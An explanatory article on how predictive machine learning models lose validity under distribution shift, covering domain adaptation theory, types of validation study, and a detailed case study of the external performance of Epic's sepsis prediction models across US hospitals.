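# Validating machine learning models in new domains and keeping them reliable in deployment

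## What it means for a model to remain valid in a new setting

A predictive machine learning model is a rule that uses the known facts of a case to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. Banks use such models to predict whether a borrower will default, and hospitals use them to predict whether a patient will deteriorate. Developers fit the rule to past cases whose outcomes are known. Other people then apply it elsewhere and later, to cases that may not resemble the original ones, and its accuracy can fall a long way even if the model itself hasn't changed.

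A model's source domain is the population, place, period and equipment from which its training data came. Its target domain is the setting in which someone intends to use it. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) defines a domain as a probability distribution over inputs together with a labelling function that gives each input's probability of a positive outcome. A distribution shift is any difference between source and target in either the input distribution or the labelling function.

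Developers usually check a model on a held-out test set: they set aside perhaps a fifth of their records at random, fit the model to the rest and count its errors on the held-out records. This guards against overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. Because the split is random, the held-out records follow the same distribution as the training records, so the error on them is a fair estimate of the error on further cases from that distribution, but not from others. A lender's held-out error is the same whether the lender then uses the model in a town much like its own or in a country where the model will fail, so it cannot be used to tell these outcomes apart in advance. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object even to calling the training and held-out records independent,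 since both come from one dataset.

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that a prediction model should be called valid only for the populations and settings in which it has been assessed.

### How a new setting can differ

An imaginary lender has a model that takes an applicant's income, debts, job and credit history (the inputs, X) and returns a probability that the loan will default within two years (the outcome, Y). The lender trained the model on loans from its home region and now wants to lend elsewhere.

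Under covariate shift, the mix of applicants, P(X), changes, but the risk of default for each kind of applicant, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, the new region may have more people in their twenties with short credit histories, but a 25-year-old with a given income and debt is just as likely to default there as in the original region.

Under label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but the distribution of characteristics within each outcome group, P(X|Y), stays the same. This can happen even if the lender doesn't enter a new market. Suppose that 2% of its loans default, but its analysts wanted more defaults to learn from, so they kept every defaulted loan and fewer than one in five of the repaid ones, making defaults 10% of the training file. The model's predicted probabilities of default will then be too high for the lender's actual loans. By Bayes' rule,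 an applicant given a 20% risk by the model has an actual risk of about 4%.

Outcome shift, which many authors call concept shift, means that the same applicant carries a different risk. For example, a large employer may close, and people whose files look like those of good borrowers in the original setting stop paying. P(Y|X) changes, possibly with no visible change in the applications.

van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the kind of change to expect in a new setting depends partly on the direction of cause and effect. A prognosis predicts an effect from its causes. Age and cholesterol come before a heart attack, for example, and a clinic with older patients changes the inputs. A diagnosis infers a disease from the symptoms it produced, so a clinic that sees more of the disease changes the frequency of the outcome,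 while the symptoms of the disease stay the same. Predicting default from income and debt resembles a prognosis, while spotting a forged application from traces of forgery resembles a diagnosis. Many models mix both kinds of input, so neither case applies cleanly.

The way inputs are measured can also change. In its home region, the lender reads incomes off payslips, but in the new region applicants type in their own. The recorded incomes can then mean something different even if the borrowers are identical. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* describes how such differences affect predictions. If the developers measured an input more precisely than the users do, the model separates positive from negative cases less well, and its probabilities are too extreme. If the users measure more precisely, separation tends to improve, but the probabilities are too close to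 the average. So a lender that switches from typed-in incomes to payslips can still get wrong probabilities, even though payslips are more precise. When users can't match the developers' measurement procedures, *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* gives a method for estimating beforehand how the mismatch is likely to affect the model's performance.

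The definition of the outcome can also differ between settings. One lender may record a default when a loan is 90 days overdue, and another only when it writes the loan off. A model trained on the first definition will seem to predict too many defaults under the second, even if borrowers behave the same way. Outcome definitions often vary in medicine too. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a review of delirium models whose 27 studies used ten assessment methods between them, from structured interviews to retrospective chart review, and reported widely varying incidence. They also cite an exercise in which seven expert radiologists read the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and agreed unanimously on 52, so moving a model to a hospital with different readers can, in effect, change the outcome somewhat.

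### Ranking, calibration, the threshold and usefulness

A shift may damage one property of a model and leave another intact, so a single performance figure is not enough to show that the model remains valid. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among applicants to whom a calibrated model assigns a 20% probability of default, one in five defaults.

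The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for extensive surgery. ADNEX's actual probabilities were also too low on average, but by much less. Among 894 women recruited after the model's development, 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied, even though its AUROC was 0.91.

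A model's calibration can also worsen over time while its ranking of patients holds steady. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, against an actual 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, against an actual 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so monitoring the AUROC alone would not have revealed the worsening calibration.

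Van Amsterdam proves two theorems about when calibration and AUROC carry over to a new setting. Suppose a model gives the correct probability for every input in the source. If only the mix of inputs changes, and the target contains no input that the source lacked, those probabilities stay correct and the model remains calibrated. The AUROC may still change because it depends on how much risk varies between cases. If every applicant in a region has a middling risk, the model can do little to separate those who will default from those who will pay. Under label shift, the scores of defaulters and the scores of payers each keep their distribution, so the AUROC stays the same, but the probabilities become wrong.

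The empirical evidence is more limited than the proofs. Van Amsterdam took 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models (an external validation tests a finished model on data from a setting not used to develop it) and compared each AUROC with the original one. The variance of the change was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures, so the half of the prediction about calibration went untested. Reviews of diagnostic models also find that the rates at which they correctly identify people with and without a disease vary with how common the disease is, which would not happen under pure label shift. With those reservations, the theory can help the lender interpret its results. A lower AUROC among more uniform applicants is not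 in itself a reason for concern. A marked change in calibration among them suggests that something besides the applicants has changed, unless the model was already miscalibrated for the kind of applicant who has become more common.

Most users never act on a ranking or a probability as such. They act when a score crosses a decision threshold, and the lender, say, refuses the loan. Sensitivity is the share of actual defaulters whom the threshold catches, specificity the share of payers whom it lets through, and positive predictive value (PPV) the share of flags that are correct. If π is the frequency of default, then

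PPV = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 screens 1,000 applicants. If 10% of them would default, it flags 60 of the 100 defaulters and 90 of the 900 payers, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 60/150, or 40%. If 2% would default, it flags 12 of the 20 defaulters and 98 of the 980 payers, so its PPV is 12/110, or about 11%. The model separates the two groups equally well in both cases. Other kinds of shift can change sensitivity and specificity too.

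Whether 11% is good enough depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does relative to the benefit of preventing a default. The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues recommends measuring this with net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a true one. Suppose preventing one default does as much good as wrongly refusing four good borrowers does harm. Each false positive then has a weight of one quarter. Since the weight equals t/(1 − t), where t is the risk threshold for refusing an applicant, the sensible threshold is 20%. Per 1,000 applicants, the flags are then worth 60 − 90/4 = 37.5 prevented defaults at the higher default rate and 12 − 98/4 = −12.5 at the lower. At the lower rate, the lender would do better to refuse nobody. The problem is applicants near the threshold,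 whose risk the model puts at 20% when it is really about 4%.

A model with a high AUROC can also add little benefit. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44 among those 894 women. Calculated from the same counts, the net benefit of performing the advanced operation on all of them is 0.43, because nearly half had cancer. Developers often omit this comparison, and *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* notes that studies of appendicitis models seldom report it.

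Even net benefit, computed from predictions and outcomes, can miss how outcomes change once people act on the model. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model may keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients, through what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. A lender could produce one by charging a higher rate to everyone with a high risk score. Some of those borrowers would default because of the rate, making the score look accurate. Conversely, if doctors treat high-risk patients well enough to prevent the event, a useful model will appear to overestimate risk. Finding out whether the model improves decisions requires comparing outcomes with and without it.

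### A ceiling on the error in the target domain

For the plain error rate, the share of cases that a model classifies wrongly, Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit. Let H be the class of models under consideration, for example all decision trees up to a certain depth. Then for every model h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the model's error in the target domain and ε_S(h) its error in the source domain, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

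The middle term measures the distance between the two input distributions, D_S and D_T, relative to the class H. Any two models in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. Half of d is the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs of models in H, so it lies between 0 and 1. Because d doesn't depend on outcomes, analysts can approximate it from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse the classifier performs, the closer the domains are. Estimating d from finite samples adds a correction to the bound, which shrinks as the samples grow.

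The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves. It is small only if some model in H is accurate in both domains.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the model whose source and target errors add up to λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h\* disagree. By the definition of d, that share exceeds the corresponding share in the source by at most ½d. The source share is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h\*. Adding these up, the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ.

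An extreme version of the lender's problem shows what λ does. Suppose the applications in the two regions are indistinguishable, so the distance d is zero, and self-employed people make up a tenth of them in each. The self-employed all repay at home and all default in the new region, while everyone else behaves the same way in both and is perfectly predictable. A model with no errors at home then has a target error of 10%. λ is also 10%, because any rule for the self-employed must be wrong in one region or the other. Since the home error and d are both zero, the bound equals λ and therefore matches the target error exactly.

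The example also shows why measuring λ requires outcomes from the target. The unlabelled applications from the new region would look the same if the self-employed there repaid their loans, but λ would then be zero, so no calculation on the applications alone can determine λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that quantifying this term usually takes at least some labelled target data. Under added assumptions, some methods can still use unlabelled data to estimate accuracy before outcomes arrive.

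Transforming the inputs until source and target look alike can reduce the middle term, but it does not guarantee accuracy on the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that no amount of such alignment can make the target error small if the best shared classifier is bad. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that alignment can itself force errors when the outcome frequencies differ. For example, if the transformed inputs have the same distribution in both places, any model using them flags the same share of cases in both. If 10% of cases default in one place and 2% in the other, that share must differ from at least one of the true default rates, and the two error rates must add up to at least 8 percentage points.

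The bound is loose in practice. If the inputs include a region code, and H contains one model that flags everyone with the new region's code and another that flags nobody, half of d equals 1. The bound is then at least 1 and rules out no error rate, even if the lender's model would work well in the new region. The bound also covers only classification error, so a model with a low bound can still be badly calibrated. It is more useful for separating what a source test measures, what unlabelled target data can add, and what can only be learned from target outcomes.

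### What each kind of test supports

Tests differ in how far their cases stand from the training data, and the claim that each supports differs accordingly.

| Test | Cases | Claim it supports for the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out set | Loans drawn by chance from the development file | Performance on further loans from the same region and years |
| Later period (temporal) | Loans made after the training loans, in the same region | Whether performance lasted over the interval tested |
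| Other site (geographical) | Loans from a region that took no part in development | Whether performance carried over to that region at that time |
| Prospective | New applications, scored as they arrive and before their outcomes exist | Performance on live data, in the place and period of the test |

A random test can hide a fault that is present in both the training and test data. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a deep learning model for hip fractures that reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set of X-rays. When the researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures from patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital process, including the scanner and the priority of the order, it dropped to 0.52, close to guessing. The associations between scanner and fracture were present in both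 the training and test images, so using them improved the model's score on the random test. Cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data in turn until every record has been tested, uses the data more efficiently but supports the same kind of claim.

Testing a model on later data from its source population reveals drift in that population. Researchers developed models to predict hospital-acquired kidney injury using patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested the models on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed near 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Such a result applies to the next year only to the extent that the next year's changes resemble the earlier ones.

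Testing a model at one other site gives only one result from a wide range of possible results. When researchers tested a model of COVID-19 mortality on 24 cohorts from 16 countries, the pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range at a new site was 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see under a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many. Developers who have data from several sites can study this variation early with internal-external cross-validation. They leave out one site, fit the model to the others, test it on the omitted site, and repeat the process for every site.

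A test in a more distant setting is not necessarily better. Sperrin and colleagues argue that if a hospital in Manchester wants to use a model on its own patients, results from other hospitals add little, and careful internal validation on sufficient data from that hospital may be enough. If a London hospital then wants to use the same model, it needs to test it on London patients. Testing a model on data from the site that will use it is called local validation. Sperrin and colleagues call a difference between the test population and the intended one a validation gap, and ask researchers to describe it openly.

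Prospective tests close part of the gap left by stored data, because the model has to work with whatever fields are filled in when the decision is made. These tests are still uncommon. In *COVID Mortality Prediction with Machine Learning Methods*, a review of 24 studies, 14 reported only internal validation, and two groups that tested prospectively found lower performance than in their internal validation. If nobody acts on the model's scores, a prospective test measures only its predictions. Showing that the model improves decisions requires a further study in which people use it.

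All of these tests need enough outcomes to be informative. Rules of thumb set the minimum at 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category, according to the 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues. A lender with a default rate of 2% therefore needs at least 5,000 loans, and must wait two years before the last of them can count as repaid or defaulted. By then, two years separate its current applicants from the ones it tested, which recreates the validation gap in time that Sperrin and colleagues regard as unavoidable.

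## A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of US hospitals

Many hospitals run prediction models that came with their record-keeping software, which the vendor has often fitted to other hospitals' patients. One of the most widely used predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. An alarm could therefore do a lot of good if it went off before staff recognized the sepsis.

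Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the US market for inpatient record systems, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Epic set the weights once, using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Every hospital used the same weights. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Epic's documentation listed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical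 Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco et al., 2026).

### Version 1 at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's scores from before the onset of sepsis had an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the alarm flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Many of the 843 correct alerts were of little use because the patients received timely antibiotics anyway. The alarm flagged 183 septic patients who did not receive timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays it flagged.

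In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such labels learns which patients doctors will treat for sepsis and has no examples of the cases doctors miss. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that fits this explanation. When another group identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.83, at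 the top of Epic's range.

Another suspected cause is that version 1 uses antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and a few hours later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model is then credited with predicting a case the doctor already suspected, a problem researchers call label leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays by changing which scores were counted. The AUROC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge, including those after sepsis had set in, and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, after also excluding every score that followed an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test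 that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). Over the same three steps, the PPV fell from 16% to 8% and then to 5%. In 85% of the septic stays, at least one such order came before the criteria were met.

Leakage probably doesn't explain all of that last drop, because early predictions are harder for any model when the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but that drop of 0.09 was smaller than the 0.15 drop for Epic's model. The difference is about what we would expect if version 1 relied partly on the doctors' own suspicions.

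Hospitals also differ in ways that affect the model even when they all use the same labels. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Version 1 of the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Patel and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where 4% to 5% did. They suggest that sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients.

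### A version trained at each hospital

In 2022 Epic released version 2, which replaced the earlier model with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects some of the errors of those before it. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis used in training to Sepsis-3, a research definition under which a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspected an infection (they took a culture and gave antibiotics) and organ function worsened at around the same time. Hospitals can now retrain the model on their own past patients, and Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for this. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

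In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed version 2 through 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting as soon as each system switched it on. The encounters included emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Each system had first trained the model on its own data. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one large academic hospital that takes complex referrals. Emory, in Georgia, contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth, in Cleveland, contributed one hospital that serves many poorer patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

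| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Version 1 kept running in the background without alerting anyone, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and at every threshold. This is good evidence that hospitals still on version 1 would gain by switching, at least if they also train the new version locally. The comparison can't separate the effect of local training from the effects of the better labels and the different type of model, because no site ran version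 2 without local training.

A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another, because the scores aren't probabilities and the same score means different things at different sites, even after local training. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, possibly far fewer. Emory would catch more cases if it used Michigan's threshold of 14, but with many more false alarms.

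MetroHealth's PPV was higher than Michigan's because the alarm's specificity was much higher there. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, which by itself would have made a larger share of alerts false. In 1,000 encounters, Michigan had 41 cases of sepsis. The alarm caught 25 of them and also flagged 163 of the other 959 patients, so 13% of its alerts were right. In 1,000 encounters, MetroHealth had 18 cases. The alarm caught 11 of them and flagged only about 39 of the other 982 patients, so roughly a fifth of its alerts were right. Sepsis was a little over twice as common at Michigan, but the rate of false alarms was about four times as high. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 6%.

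Part of the difference in specificity may come from how long patients stayed. An encounter without sepsis counts as a false alarm if any of its scores crosses the threshold. The median Michigan patient had 93 scores and the median MetroHealth patient had 11, so the alarm had many more chances to go off wrongly at Michigan. When the researchers judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, specificity was 0.96 at both sites.

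Length of stay probably isn't the whole explanation, since Michigan's AUROC for individual scores was also lower (0.75 against 0.86). The researchers point out that 60% of MetroHealth's cases began in the emergency department, against 39% of Michigan's, and that sepsis patients arrive with is easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes some patients who became septic early. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who became septic during that period. These patients made up 10% of the septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan. In practice the alarm missed them, and counting them as missed means it caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

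### Judging the stay or judging each score

Most early studies of these models judged each hospital stay as a whole, often by its highest score. The alternative is to check whether sepsis followed each score within a set number of hours. The two methods can give very different results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The model flagged 7,183 patients, of whom 2,253 had sepsis at some point in their stay, a PPV of 31%. Only 550 developed it within six hours of the alert, a PPV of 7.6%. About half of the 2,253 alerts came after sepsis had begun, so the 31% figure includes many alerts that gave no advance warning.

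A model that is right about a patient can still look bad when researchers judge each score separately. Suppose a patient becomes septic 60 hours after arriving, and all 240 of the earlier scores are above the threshold. Researchers who judge the stay as a whole would count one case correctly caught. If they count a score as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, 48 of the scores are right and 192 are wrong.

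In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, individual scores had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 and a PPV of 3% to 5% for predicting sepsis within 12 hours. Staff would have to check or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would become septic in that time. Counting sepsis at any later point in the stay reduced the number to between 4 and 8. The researchers think the longer limit suits decisions made once per stay, such as adding someone to a watchlist. For an alert that interrupts a nurse for immediate action, the shorter limit seems closer to what the nurse experiences.

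The largest gap between the two methods comes from a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which applied both to 31,951 stays at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. It tested version 2 as Epic supplies it, with no local training and with the alerts hidden from staff. The AUROC was 0.86 when measured by stay and 0.62 when measured by prediction. At a threshold of 25, there were 6 false alerts for each true one when measured by stay and 24 when measured by prediction.

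Tuttle and colleagues argue that evaluating the model once per hospital stay overstates its performance. For each septic patient, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. No one can identify those eight hours in advance, and using them leaves out false alarms earlier in a septic patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

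Stay length can also lower a model's AUROC. In Kamran and colleagues' study, which covered only admitted patients, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. The study judged both groups by their highest score, and the patients without sepsis had far more time to reach a high one. This could have lowered version 1's AUROC and might help explain how a model can score below 0.5.

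The 0.62 from Tufts isn't directly comparable with the 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores at the four health systems. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, which compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Pooling all hours can raise the AUROC if scores tend to be higher at times when sepsis is more common. At Tufts, alerts were most frequent in the first two hours and 72% of sepsis cases began within the first twelve, so a pooled figure would be higher partly because the model scored new arrivals higher. The low figure is therefore due more to the method than to differences between Tufts patients and others.

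Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still wrong. At Tufts, the same rule lowered the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues attribute the drop to early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis and can silence alerts during the hours when a warning would have been useful.

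### Three definitions of the same disease

Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 earlier encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, then ran it at the system's nine hospitals. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the model couldn't influence the treatments that the researchers later used to identify sepsis. The researchers evaluated the scores from 198,494 encounters against each of three definitions of sepsis. The PPV and warning time below are for a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity.

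| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Federal reporting of hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients most accurately under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but its alerts were right most often under Sepsis-3, which counts about two and a half times as many patients as septic. A hospital manager accountable for SEP-1 results and a researcher who uses Sepsis-3 could therefore disagree about the model without either being wrong.

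For Sepsis-3, version 2's balanced threshold was a score of 9, which caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. At Michigan in 2018 and 2019, version 1 flagged a similar share of stays (18%) and had a similar share of false alerts (its PPV was 12%), but it caught only 33% of cases. The comparison is rough because the patients and definitions differed, but version 2 seems to find many more cases with a similar amount of disruption.

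The results also depend on which patients are included. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Much of the overall figure thus reflects the model's ability to distinguish people well enough to go home from people ill enough to stay, which staff can often do without an alarm. When the researchers evaluated individual scores over the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to nearly everyone in intensive care being at high risk, which leaves smaller differences between patients for the model to detect.

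The AUROC at Michigan rose from 0.63 in 2018 and 2019 to 0.82 in the later study, but for the same reason, version 2 can't be credited with the whole increase. The earlier test covered only admitted patients, while the later one included people who went home from the emergency department. The comparison of the two versions on the same patients is more reliable.

### Before anyone has acted

Version 1 failed when researchers counted only the scores from before clinicians began to act, but version 2 has done much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off at the four health systems from the onset of sepsis to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. For the cases the alarm caught, the median warning before that first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

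The results from Mass General Brigham are more mixed. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC didn't fall when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or for intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition. This seems too generous, because a lactate order is often the first sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. In Kamran and colleagues' data, it was the first of the relevant orders in 47% of stays. However, precision rose under the lactate restriction, which may mean that a larger share of the remaining patients had sepsis. If so, the two AUROCs describe different groups. Version 2's inputs still include the medications that a patient has received, so some leakage remains possible.

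A harder problem is that Sepsis-3 itself depends on what clinicians do. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis and the patient never received a culture and antibiotics, the patient counts as not having had sepsis, and any alarm for that patient counts as false. These tests therefore cannot credit the alarm with finding the patients for whom it would be most valuable. Manual review of patient records could identify some of them, but it is too slow for hundreds of thousands of encounters.

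Live alerts may also change the labels. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders would help the patient count as a sepsis case, which the model would then appear to have predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that sepsis rates after the switch to version 2 were in line with earlier rates. They also note that all four sites had previously used version 1 for alerts, so the change in practice was small. The problem does not arise at Tufts and Mass General Brigham, where the scores were hidden.

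### The pooled results and Epic's reply

Patel and colleagues searched for external validations of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025 and included 22 studies. They pooled three studies of version 1 of the sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), with the whole interval below Epic's range. Two other tools also did worse than Epic had reported, with 0.70 against 0.73 for predicting readmission and 0.76 against 0.89 for predicting death within a year. Epic's index of general deterioration came close to the company's figure, at 0.79 against 0.80.

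The pooled AUROC of 0.65 is less reliable than one would expect from 922,754 patients. Nine of its eleven results come from the study of networked hospitals, and the other two come from Michigan over overlapping periods, so some patients are probably counted twice. For one of the Michigan results, Patel and colleagues had to choose among the three AUROCs that Kamran and colleagues reported (0.87, 0.62 and 0.47). They used the 0.62, which came from predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. They also estimate that 99.7% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between settings rather than chance, so a hospital can predict very little from the average about how the model will perform on its own wards. They recommend that hospitals run a model silently before they use it.

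An Epic spokesperson, quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, responded that most of the studies concerned the company's first-generation models, that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to their own patients, and that the four-system study had independently validated it. The spokesperson added that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally.

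The reply is fair about the sepsis model, since all the pooled results for it concern version 1. Independent results for version 2 have also been much closer to Epic's own. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 to Wong and colleagues, and the AUROCs at their four sites ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. But more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, which had performed badly. Sites also still differ after local training, with thresholds ranging from 14 to 37.

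### A model that carried over

Duke University's Sepsis Watch suggests that a sepsis model can move to new hospitals without losing its accuracy. Duke developed this deep learning model, a neural network with many layers, for its own emergency department. It updates each patient's risk every hour from fixed facts, such as age, and changing ones, such as vital signs and medications. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) tested the model at Duke, including on patients from a later period. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a later test on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, by a team that included several of the model's developers. The AUROC was about as high there as at Duke. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, calls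 such results uncommon among sepsis models.

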